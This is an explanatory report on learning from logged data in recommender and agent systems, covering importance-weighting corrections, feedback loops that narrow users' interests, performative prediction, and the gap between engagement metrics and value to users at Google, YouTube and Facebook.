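"Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems" describes an experiment on Bing's ad reserves, the minimum scores ads needed to appear in prominent positions. The researchers multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95 per cent of cases. They recorded 22 million pages over five weeks, then reweighted them to estimate the number of prominent ads, clicks and revenue per page for a range of reserves that Bing had not tested. To check the estimates, they ran a separate slice of traffic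 with reserves about 18 per cent lower, and the measured results matched closely. The uncertainty grew sharply outside the range the random numbers covered.

Randomising slightly increased the number of prominent ads, and any effect on clicks and revenue was too small to detect. Researchers could also use the same data to answer questions nobody had asked when the experiment began, such as what would happen if Bing raised reserves only for certain searches.

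Bottou and colleagues also found a way to make the weights less extreme. Many different reserves produce the same page, and the user sees only the page. So the weight can be the page's probability under the new settings divided by its probability under the old ones, whichever reserve produced it. If a page had a 22 per cent chance under the old settings and would have a 34 per cent chance under the new ones, its weight is 34/22, or about 1.5. This considerably widened the range of reserves for which their estimates were accurate.

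### Training on old choices at YouTube

Weights can also correct training. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe a YouTube model that picks candidate videos from a catalogue of millions for a separate model to rank. They trained it with REINFORCE, a method that raises the probability of each recommended video in proportion to the reward that follows, here the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours. The method assumes that the current model made the recommendations, but the data was hours old and much of it came from other recommenders.

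Without a correction, a model trained on an earlier system's choices favours what that system showed often. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues used ten videos worth 1 to 10 points, and the old policy showed the worst video most often and the best one least. Uncorrected training gives each video a share of recommendations proportional to its value times how often the old policy showed it. The best video gets only 4.5 per cent, while the two in the middle get 13.6 per cent each. With the correction, the model learned to pick the best video.

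The correction multiplies each training example by the weight $\pi/\beta$, the new model's probability of recommending the video divided by the old one's. An exact correction would also need ratios for how often the new model would bring users to the same point and for every later recommendation that contributed to the reward. Chen and colleagues left these out, accepting a small bias to greatly reduce noise. They also capped the weight at about 20. YouTube had not logged the old probabilities, so they trained an extra output of the same network to predict which video the mixture of older recommenders would choose.

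A further change allows for the fact that YouTube shows several videos at once. If the system makes $K$ independent draws, a video with probability $\pi$ per draw appears with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Its slope with respect to $\pi$ is

$$K(1-\pi)^{K-1},$$

and training multiplies each update by this number. With $K=16$, a video with a 0.1 per cent chance per draw gets a multiplier of 15.8. One with a 10 per cent chance already appears on 81 per cent of pages and gets only 3.3. At 50 per cent the multiplier is almost zero, so training stops pushing that video and leaves room for others. The derivation assumes that a user responds to at most one video per page and that a video's value doesn't depend on the others beside it.

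In live tests, the basic correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the uncorrected model's most frequent picks. Watch time did not change significantly, but users watched 0.53 per cent more videos. Adding the correction for recommending several videos at once raised watch time by 0.85 per cent, while the number of videos watched fell by 0.16 per cent. When Chen and colleagues raised the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52 per cent. They suspect that the model overfitted to a few logged choices that happened to earn a high reward.

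Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, cautions against adding up these gains, because each improved model became the baseline for the next test. He also notes that no test isolated the value of counting later rewards, so the evidence supports better correction of single choices.

### From one choice to a whole session

Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, put back some of the later ratios that YouTube left out. They trained a music recommender on a public set of five billion interactions. The weight for each song was the product of up to ten ratios, one for that song and one for each of the next nine in the session. They estimated the reward per session from likes and listening time:

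| Training method | Estimated reward per session |
|---|---|
| Imitate every recommendation in the log | 0.605 |
| Imitate only songs that users liked or finished | 0.618 |
| REINFORCE without weights | 0.613 |
| REINFORCE with one ratio per weight | 0.625 |
| REINFORCE with up to ten ratios | 0.631 |

Using fifteen ratios worked no better than using ten. The best cap on the weights was 0.5, lower than the weight of 1 that a song gets when the old and new models agree. With a cap this low, the weights mainly reduce the influence of choices the new model is now less likely to make, and hardly ever boost a rare success.

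Matveev and colleagues did not run a live test, and their estimates depend on weights and on a model that predicts users' reactions. A simpler estimate that used only weights gave the new policy a reward of 1.47, about two and a half times the 0.59 that real sessions in the log had earned. They attribute the high figure to the cap and to errors in estimating the old policy's probabilities. If ten songs can cause this much error, a long agent task will be even harder to evaluate this way.

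### Fifty steps

Lefortier and colleagues measured how quickly the problem grows with the number of products in a banner. The advertising company Criteo fills each banner with one to six products. They recorded the probability with which Criteo chose each banner and averaged 1 divided by that probability, which determines how large the weights can get. The average was about 12 for banners with one product, 329 for two, 19,000 for three and 3.5 billion for six. Their 130 million or so banners with six products were far too few for reliable estimates, and they confined their benchmark to banners with one.

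An agent's task is a longer chain of choices, so its weight is the product of more ratios. If the new model is 10 per cent more likely than the old one to take each of 50 logged steps, the weight is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. If it is 10 per cent less likely each time, the weight is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. If every logged task were one of these two kinds, about 8 in every 1,000 would need to have the large weight for the weights to average 1. Those 8 would account for more than 99 per cent of the total weight, so the model would learn almost entirely from them.

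Real ratios go up and down within a task and partly cancel. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, calculate the effect for ratios that vary independently. If the logarithm of each ratio has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the whole weight after $t$ steps is

$$e^{t\sigma^2}-1.$$

A useful summary is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tasks that would give an equally precise estimate. As a share of all logged tasks, it is roughly $e^{-t\sigma^2}$:

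| Typical variation per step | 50 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 0.005% | almost nothing |
| 1% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

For a language model every token is a step, so an agent that makes 50 tool calls can easily take 10,000 steps, far more than the 50 that look manageable here. Its old logs are useful only if the new model's probabilities differ from the old one's by no more than about 1 per cent per token, which means the two models are nearly the same.

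Bing's method of weighting the page doesn't help much. The developer sees only the finished edit, so ideally the weight would compare how likely each model was to produce that edit. But calculating that requires adding up the probabilities of every token sequence that leads to it.

The old probabilities may also be missing. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that the model version needed for the correction may no longer be available, which makes the ratio ambiguous. An agent's logs may mix several models, prompts and versions. A company can avoid missing probabilities by storing each token's probability when the model generates it, starting before it needs the data.

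### Keeping the data fresh

One solution is to learn only from attempts by a model almost identical to the current one. In the laboratory, the model attempts a batch of problems, updates, and attempts the next batch with its new weights. This is slow for long tasks because the training computers wait for the longest attempts to finish. Many systems therefore generate attempts and train at the same time, so the data comes from a slightly outdated model. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes a large-scale system of this kind in which the lag may be a single update and a cap limits each token's ratio. A higher cap means less bias and more noise, as it did at YouTube.

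Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, tested longer lags on a model with 7 billion weights that was learning competition mathematics. With data ten updates old, the effective sample size fell until a few attempts dominated each update, and then accuracy collapsed, even with the best cap they could find. Their remedy shrinks the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and adjusts the rewards to reduce noise. With it, the model reached 71.6 per cent accuracy, against 72.0 per cent with completely fresh data, and training took 93 hours of GPU time instead of 134.

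For longer attempts, with up to 12,000 tokens and five tool calls, Huang and colleagues let the data lag by only two updates, but training with a cap alone still collapsed. Training with their method took 169 GPU hours and reached 27.8 per cent on a mathematics exam, compared with 420 hours and 26.7 per cent for training on fresh data.

Cai and colleagues replace the product of ratios with its geometric mean, so 50 ratios of 1.1 give a weight of 1.1 instead of 117. The variance shrinks as the task gets longer. This weight is not the exact correction, but training with it was more stable than with two common methods that collapsed as the model's answers grew longer.

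All these experiments used problems whose answers could be checked automatically, and the lag was a few updates within one training run. A company that releases a new model every month learns from people's use of a model that is a month of training behind the one it is updating. Releasing every few hours, as Cursor does for this reason, keeps the gap small, but not for results that take a long time to arrive. If someone finds a bug 90 days after an agent wrote it, a company on that schedule may have released several hundred versions in the meantime.

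### Learning from old data without the weights

For those late results, a company needs methods that work on old data. The simplest is to keep the successful tasks and train the new model to imitate them. Each kept task has the same weight regardless of length, so none can dominate. In the music experiment, weighted training improved on imitating everything, and imitating only the songs that users liked or finished achieved about half of that improvement.

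Imitating past successes, however, preserves the old system's preferences. In the example of ads X and Y, 90 of the 110 clicks went to X, so a model trained this way would show X 82 per cent of the time, although Y is twice as good. The model would also learn nothing from failures. Similarly, an agent trained this way would still rarely use a good method that the old version rarely tried.

Some methods fall between imitation and full correction. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) lists several for language models, including one that chooses old outputs by how recent and successful they are and one that mixes old attempts with fresh ones.

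A company can also use the logs to train a reward model, which predicts how a user would judge a piece of work. The current agent then attempts old tasks again, and the reward model scores the new attempts. This gives the agent new training data, though the judgements behind it are old. Each task needs a saved starting point. A coding agent can go back to the code as it was before the original change, but an agent that negotiated with a supplier can't repeat the conversation. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a simulator on old logs to predict how the agent's surroundings would respond to a new agent. They use it to compare agents before release, without letting the new one take real actions.

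Both kinds of model can inherit the bias in the logs. Bottou and colleagues cite a medical study in which a less invasive treatment for kidney stones succeeded in 83 per cent of patients and open surgery in 78 per cent. But surgery did better on both small and large stones. Doctors had mostly used the less invasive treatment on small stones, which are easier to treat. Similarly, if an agent tends to patch easy bugs and redesign the code for hard ones, a reward model that doesn't account for how hard each bug was will overrate patches.

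Reward models are also least reliable for work unlike anything in the log, and training pushes the agent towards actions they overrate. Rawat describes how Meta handled this in a system that bids for advertisers. Engineers added small random changes to the bids of about 200,000 week-long campaigns, which lowered performance by about half a per cent while it lasted. They then trained a model to predict the value of each bid, with a penalty that lowered its predictions for bids unlike those in the log. Campaigns averaged about 6,000 decisions, far too many for a product of ratios. In a live test, the new system improved Meta's performance measure by 0.17 per cent, a small but statistically significant gain over a controller that was already good.

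An agent could use the same kind of deliberate randomness in a few places. Suppose that at the start of each task it chooses a patch 90 per cent of the time and a redesign 10 per cent, and records its choice and those probabilities. If the same model then carries out whichever it picked, the probabilities of all the later tokens cancel when the company compares this rule with another. The company can estimate how a 50/50 rule would do by weighting the patch results by 0.56 and the redesign results by 5, however many steps the task takes. It would learn only about that one decision, and only for the model version that did the work. But it could use results that arrived months later, as long as it had kept the record.

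## Does a system that trains on its own effects narrow over time?

The corrections for old logs assume that a person's reaction to a video doesn't depend on what the system showed them before. That assumption fails if the earlier videos changed what the person likes.

Suppose someone watches a sailing video out of curiosity, and a month later their feed shows little except sailing videos. The system may have stopped learning about their other interests, because it gets reactions only to what it shows. Or the videos may have made them more interested in sailing. Exploration and reweighting can fill gaps in the system's data, but they don't undo a change in the person, whose clicks on sailing videos now reflect a real interest.

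Recommender and advertising systems that learn online and AI agents that learn from deployment both form feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the data it next trains on. Such a loop is called degenerate if it drives interests or outputs ever further towards an extreme.

### How an interest runs away

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses "filter bubble" for the limited selection that a system shows, and "echo chamber" for the change that repeated exposure causes in a person's interest. To study the echo chamber alone, the paper considers a system that shows one item repeatedly. The user's interest is a number $\mu$, which the logistic formula from Google's click model converts into the chance of a click. An interest of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance.

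In their simplest model, each showing changes the interest by a fixed rule:

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1+k)\,\mu_t+b.$$

If $b=0$ and $k=0.05$, each showing multiplies interest by 1.05. An interest that starts at 0.2 reaches $0.2\times1.05^{50}$, or about 2.3, after 50 showings, and the chance of a click rises from 55 to 91 per cent. For someone who starts at −0.2, the same 50 showings lower the chance from 45 to 9 per cent. The gap between the two people's chances of clicking grows from 10 to 82 percentage points.

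The constant $b$ moves the tipping point from 0 to $-b/k$. With $b=-0.02$ the tipping point is 0.4, so the person who started at 0.2 now loses interest and, after 50 showings, clicks 13 per cent of the time. If $k$ lies between −2 and 0, there is no tipping point and interest settles at $-b/k$. With $k=-0.05$ and $b=0.02$, everyone's interest ends up near 0.4, which gives a 60 per cent chance of a click. Whether interest settles or keeps moving in one direction therefore depends on how people respond to repetition, which no recommender controls.

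Real reactions are partly random, so Jiang and colleagues also define degeneracy for interests that move by chance. A user's interests are weakly degenerate if

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|=\infty,$$

which means that their distance from where they started keeps exceeding any limit one cares to name, though they may come back in between. They are strongly degenerate if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|=\infty,$$

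which means that they pass every limit and stay beyond it.

Apart from a technical condition, weak degeneracy requires only a level of interest above which showing the item always has some chance of raising interest, and below which it always has some chance of lowering it. A person whose interest rose or fell at random with equal probability would meet this condition, so weak degeneracy does not prove that exposure reinforces interest. Strong degeneracy also requires that no single showing changes interest by more than a fixed amount, and that interest rises on average once it is very high and falls on average once it is very low. Both results assume that the system keeps showing the item forever.

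### What speeds narrowing and what slows it

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user and 100 items. At each of 5,000 steps a recommender showed five items, and the user clicked or ignored each one. For about half of the items, a click raised the user's interest by up to 0.01 and an ignored showing lowered it by the same amount. The other items worked the opposite way, which pulls interest back towards the middle. They ran each recommender 30 times:

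| Recommender | What it shows | Speed of narrowing | Do new items stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Items whose appeal grows fastest with clicks | Fastest | No |
| Oracle | Items the user likes most now, with no errors | Second | No |
| Thompson sampling | Highest random draws | Third | Yes, if they arrive at a steady rate |
| UCB | Unseen items, then the highest upper bounds | Fourth | Almost, even if arrivals slow down |
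| Random | Any five items | Slowest | Yes, even if arrivals slow down |

Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed its list to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Random choice shows each item about 250 times in 5,000 steps, so interest in it can move by at most 2.5, compared with 50 for an item shown at every step.

The two Oracles are the most accurate models possible, and they narrowed the user's interests fastest. A model that predicts exactly what a user likes shows them those items, and their clicks strengthen the interests they already have. In this simulation, the Optimal Oracle was the worst policy for narrowing and also got the most clicks in the long run.

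Adding a little random noise to the Oracle's scores to make it explore sped up narrowing. Without noise, the Oracle keeps recommending the items the user happened to like at the start, while a little noise lets it find others whose appeal grows faster. More noise slowed narrowing because the Oracle spread its recommendations more widely.

A larger pool of items only delayed narrowing for UCB. With 10,000 items, it had not begun to narrow after 5,000 steps because it was still trying items it had hardly shown. The Oracles narrowed faster with more items, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a very reinforcing item.

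The more lasting remedy was a steady supply of new items. A system that runs forever on a fixed pool must show at least one item an unlimited number of times. If five new items arrive at every step, it could show each item only once. Jiang and colleagues tested pools that started at 100 items and grew over 10,000 steps, either at a constant rate to about 50,000 or at a slowing rate to 600. They recommend constant growth together with continuous random exploration. Their simulation covers one user and assumes that interest in one item doesn't affect interest in another.

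### Narrowing when tastes stay the same

Another simulation, in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), fixed how much each of 100 users would enjoy every item, so all the narrowing came from the training data. In each round, a user chose one item based on how much they expected to enjoy it and how high the recommender had ranked it. Tenth place carried about 16 per cent as much weight as first place.

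The researchers paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar, and measured their overlap as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. If two people have each chosen ten items and five are the same, their overlap is 5 out of 15, or 33 per cent. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared this figure with the overlap under ideal recommendations based on users' true tastes.

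When the recommenders trained only once, similarity between users rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained in every round, similarity rose past the ideal level and kept rising, with no matching gain in enjoyment. This happened with every recommender except the random one. The users who enjoyed their choices least were generally those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. In a preliminary test, importance weights reduced the excess similarity and increased enjoyment.

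Chaney and colleagues measured a loss of variety between people, which can happen even if each person's own choices stay varied. A recommender that sends everybody the same wide mixture would do badly on their measure and well on Jiang's.

### Models that change what they predict

Recommenders are one example of systems whose predictions can change the outcomes they predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and ask what happens when an organisation keeps retraining a model on the results of its own predictions.

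The arithmetic in the theory's biased-coin example also works for a video. Suppose a group of visitors would click on the video 60 per cent of the time if the model predicted 50 per cent, and each point the prediction rises above 50 adds 0.3 points to the true rate, perhaps because a higher prediction earns the video a better place on the page. If the model predicts 60 per cent, the click rate is 63 per cent. After retraining, it predicts 63 per cent and the rate rises to 63.9. With further retraining, the prediction and the click rate converge at about 64.3 per cent.

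Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable model, because retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error figures would not show that it had moved people by more than four points. A model can therefore be stable even after a good deal of narrowing.

The stable model also doesn't have the lowest error. A prediction of 75 per cent would produce a true rate of 67.5 per cent and an average squared error of 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model. The prediction is 7.5 percentage points too high, but it makes visitors easier to predict, which lowers the error by more than the mistake raises it. Training that took full account of a model's own influence could therefore favour pushing people towards predictable behaviour.

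Retraining settles down if people's reactions are weak enough. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the data moves when the model's weights change, $\beta$ how sharply the gradient of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ how strongly the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the process converges if

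$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

If each retraining multiplies the distance by 0.3, four retrainings remove more than 99 per cent of it. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, or the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it jams. A model retrained on the jam would send everyone down the other road, and the next version would send them back.

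Neural networks don't meet the curvature condition. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining settles in a broader class of problems if it also uses data gathered under earlier versions of the model, which is a reason to keep old logs. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic theory also assumes people respond to each model as if it were the first they had met, whereas Jiang's user is affected by every earlier showing.

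### What researchers find on real platforms

Experiments on real people have mostly looked at politics, and they have found much weaker effects than the simulations.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) separated the recommender's influence from the viewer's own choices. The study used the viewing histories of 125 people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations saw less partisan videos on average than the account that followed the history, and the difference was largest for the most partisan viewers. Recommendations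 also did not become more extreme as the sequence went on. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that the median American Facebook user got 50.4 per cent of what they saw from politically like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. In a sample of 23,377 users, the researchers then cut like-minded content from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent of the feed for a randomly chosen group, for three months around the 2020 election. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the study was large enough to rule out effects of more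 than 0.12 standard deviations. The treated users became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests that their own preferences drove much of their engagement with such posts.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did the reverse and increased the slant. The researchers built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, the site offered four videos after each one, either two from each political side or three from the same side as the last video. The slanted version changed what people watched. For example, the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose was 12 percentage points lower than with the balanced list, about the difference random clicking would have produced. But participants' opinions on gun control and the minimum wage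 barely moved. The largest significant shift was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the researchers, Chaney and Stewart, had also worked on the simulation in which retraining made users too alike.

Studies of topics support the idea of narrowing more than studies of politics do. In *PersonaAct* (2026), two simulated viewers used the real Chinese video site Bilibili, and after 800 interactions the variety of recommendations had fallen by 20 per cent for one and 40 per cent for the other. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* describes a year-long study of new users of a short-video platform, whose viewing became more uniform. More accurate personalisation did not necessarily increase this narrowing, which conflicts with the Oracle result.

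Other evidence is less clear. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok users spent most of each day's viewing time on a few topics, but that those topics kept changing over six months. In a week of data from another short-video platform, *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) found narrowing among people who watched fewer than three videos a day, but not among more active users. For news, Jiang and colleagues cite several studies that found evidence against filter bubbles, and *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarisation, concludes that the evidence fits a narrowed selection of content better than complete enclosure.

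### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

In a simulation, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) found that the variety of recommended films fell by about 7 per cent over ten rounds of retraining (*Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*). The simulated users watched every recommended film and gave it exactly the rating the model had predicted, so the model never received any new information about them. Unlike these simulated users, real people ignore suggestions, follow links from other sites and get bored.

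The field experiments, however, test only part of the loop. Liu and colleagues' participants watched for 23 minutes on average, on a site that did not retrain on their choices. Facebook's users had already seen personalised feeds for years before the three-month experiment, so it could not measure the effect of those years. Hosseinmardi's automated accounts have no interests that a video could change, so they show what YouTube recommends but not how viewers respond to it. All three studies could have missed a slow effect on people's tastes.

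Real platforms already use some of the remedies for narrowing. New videos arrive constantly, many sites reserve places for unfamiliar ones, and YouTube changed its recommender substantially in 2019, before these studies. So a small effect on such a platform is consistent with a strong tendency to narrow that engineers have learned to offset. The null results are also in some doubt. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* notes criticism that undocumented changes to the content distorted some of the experiments on altered feeds.

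The field evidence counts against rapid, automatic narrowing of political views on today's large platforms. It is much weaker evidence about new kinds of products without those platforms' safeguards, or about effects that build up over years.

### How an agent could narrow

Users choose an agent's tasks, so its training data can narrow even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose developers give a coding agent 50 testing tasks and 50 database tasks a month, and it succeeds on 80 per cent of the testing tasks and 40 per cent of the database tasks. If disappointed developers give it a fifth fewer database tasks each month, it will receive only about 13 a month after six months. Its overall success rate will have risen from 60 to 72 per cent without any improvement on either kind of task, and the company will be getting about a quarter as much data on database tasks, where the agent most needs to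 improve.

Hardly any two agent tasks are the same, so agents get a steady supply of new ones, which resembles the best remedy in Jiang's simulation. But an agent makes the same kinds of choices, such as between a patch and a redesign or between two popular libraries, thousands of times a day. These choices could reinforce themselves as recommendations from a fixed pool of videos do. Developers who see one style all day may come to find it natural and approve it more readily, or they may tire of it. As with videos, the outcome depends on which reaction is stronger.

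The agent's output also becomes its later input. A coding agent reads the files in a project before adding to them, so its earlier code influences its next edit even if its weights stay fixed. If the agent's developer then trains it on that project, the same habits enter the weights and spread to other customers. This could make customers' code excessively similar, as Chaney and colleagues found with viewers' behavior.

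Published measurements of these loops in coding and writing tools are scarce. The closest evidence comes from recommenders built on language models. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) replayed records of people's choices of films, books and local businesses, dividing the later part of each record into five periods. In each period, the model recommended as many items as the person had chosen. The researchers added those recommendations to the person's history as if they were choices, then trained the model on the updated history.

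In the film data, one model's recall (the share of people's real later choices that it recommended) fell by up to 6 per cent over the five periods. When half of the added items were people's real choices, recall rose by 24 per cent. A language model that wrote user profiles got 93 per cent of occupations wrong, calling many users film critics, and its error rate was still above 93 per cent at the end. Retraining could not correct these guesses because it added no new evidence about anyone's job.

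Park and colleagues also looked at which item in a person's history most influenced the next recommendation. For 86 to 92 per cent of users it was one of the model's own earlier suggestions, which they read as a sign that the model reinforces itself. However, those suggestions were also the most recent items in the history. With half as many of them, the figure fell roughly in proportion, to between 45 and 65 per cent, so the model may simply favour recent items whatever their source.

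Park and colleagues describe the version of their simulation with no human choices as a stress test, not a realistic product. A coding agent also gets evidence that the simulation lacks, because a program that doesn't compile fails however often the agent has written similar code before. But a compiler doesn't reject a function for being twice as long as necessary, or for using the same library as every other project. So narrowing is more likely in style and design than in whether the code runs.

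Some precautions are easy to take. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to record what the recommender showed alongside what people did. A company could likewise mark which lines an agent wrote and which of those a person later rewrote, then give less weight in training to the lines nobody changed. It can also test every new version on a fixed set of tasks that includes the kinds users have stopped bringing to the agent. In the example above, that test would show that the success rate on database work was still 40 per cent while the overall rate had climbed to 72.

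## What happens when clicks and approval stand in for value to the user?

A metric can stop tracking what it is meant to measure, as when an agent's success rate rises but the agent gets no better. Advertising and video companies know this problem well, because they can count billions of clicks but seldom learn whether users were glad they clicked. They therefore train on engagement proxies, which are measurable reactions such as clicks, watch time or thumbs-ups that stand in for value to the user.

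### The best case for the click

Clicks track value to the user most reliably in search advertising. McMahan and colleagues argued in their 2013 slides that charging advertisers per click aligns incentives. The search engine earns money only when someone clicks, so it has reason to show only relevant ads, which are the only ads users want to see. Advertisers pay only for people who took an interest. When someone searches for waterproof hiking boots and clicks an ad for a pair, the user, the advertiser and the search engine probably all benefit.

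A click doesn't always mean that the user found something valuable. An accidental tap on a phone is logged as the same 1 as a click from an eager buyer, and the advertiser pays the same price for both. Misleading headlines do more damage because they reliably attract extra clicks. Suppose 4 per cent of searchers click an honest ad for boots, and three-quarters of them find what they wanted. Another ad promises a discount that the shop doesn't offer, and 6 per cent of searchers click it, but only one in six of them is satisfied. The honest ad satisfies 3 searchers in 100 and the misleading one satisfies 1, but at equal bids a perfectly calibrated click model ranks the misleading ad first.

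Advertisers can avoid much of this by paying for conversions, since people who clicked by accident or under a false impression rarely buy. But neither clicks nor purchases show that people who keep seeing bad ads stop looking at ads.

### Ads that teach people to ignore ads

Google's engineers call this change ads blindness and its opposite ads sightedness. Ordinary A/B tests can hardly detect either, because people who see more ads immediately click on more of them, and this effect is much larger than the slow change in their habits. The immediate effect also varies with the season and with every other change to the system, so engineers can't reliably subtract it.

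Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, solved this by showing one group of users the new ads and another the old ones for several months, then showing both groups identical ads. Any difference between the groups in how readily they click during this last period must come from what they learned earlier.

That design measures the change only after the treatment has ended. To track it during the treatment, Hohnhold and colleagues added another group that got the new ads, made up of different people each day from a large pool who otherwise saw the old ads. On any given day both groups saw the same ads, but only the long-term group had been seeing them for weeks, so the difference between the groups' clicks was the effect of experience.

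In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's readiness to click moved gradually to a new level along an exponential curve, at about the same speed. It rose or fell depending on the quality of the ads they had seen, measured by how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were.

A made-up example shows how this can mislead a company. Suppose extra ads immediately raise clicks by 10 per cent, but people's willingness to click gradually falls by 12 per cent, with a time constant of 60 days. After two weeks, clicks are still up by 7 per cent. After three months the gain has gone, and in the long run clicks are down by 3 per cent.

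Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, which gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business gained. They had few data points, because each one required a study of about three months. They could predict the effects of showing different ads much better than the effects of redesigning the page.

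Facebook found a similar reversal with clickbait. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and collects the related public evidence. In one Facebook experiment, a random group of users got a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that push down low-quality posts. The terms against clickbait and against pages crammed with ads mattered most. Compared with other users, this group saw about 0.4 per cent more posts after a month but was less active after two years. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, and a test of that length would have favoured the clickbait.

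### From clicks to satisfaction at YouTube

YouTube says it noticed in 2011 that people often clicked on videos they didn't watch. In its example, someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a promising title and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer tries several more videos before finding the real footage. A system trained on clicks would count every click in that frustrating search as a success.

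When YouTube added watch time to its recommender in 2012, views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's report that more people kept returning in the long run. People can still regret the time they spent, for example after staying up late to watch random videos. So YouTube began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so a model predicts their ratings, and the company keeps some real ratings out of training to check the predictions. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommender had changed in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

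In 2015 YouTube also started to demote sensational, tabloid-style videos. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite, total watch time was 0.5 per cent lower after three weeks than it would have been without the change, but 0.5 per cent higher after two and a half months. As with Google's ads, a short test would have led to the wrong conclusion about the long-term effect.

Satisfaction is also a flawed measure, because some people report being very satisfied with videos that claim the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore has human reviewers judge the accuracy of news and information videos, and trains a model to copy their judgements. These judgements can override viewers' ratings. In 2019, YouTube began to demote misleading videos that came close to breaking its rules, and the time Americans spent watching them through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to fell by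 70 per cent.

YouTube no longer treats any one measure as enough. In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery there, said that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value", according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. He gave the example of someone who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes. YouTube now weights each signal according to the person, the moment and the device. For instance, a thumbs-down means more on a phone, where it takes less effort than on a television.

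### Facebook's points for reactions

Facebook tried to measure value to the user more closely by giving some reactions more weight than others. In 2016 it let people respond to a post with emoji for love, laughter, surprise, sadness or anger as well as with a "like". From 2017 its ranking counted each of these emoji as five likes, according to internal documents reported in The Washington Post (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*). Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline made this look like a bonus for anger, when all five emoji had the same weight. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that an emoji showed a stronger emotional response than a like, and it wanted to reverse a decline in people talking to each other.

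In 2018 Facebook made "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and shares, the main goal of its ranking. Nieman Lab cites a 2019 report which found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. People comment on posts that annoy them and posts they enjoy, so giving weight to comments in the ranking promotes both.

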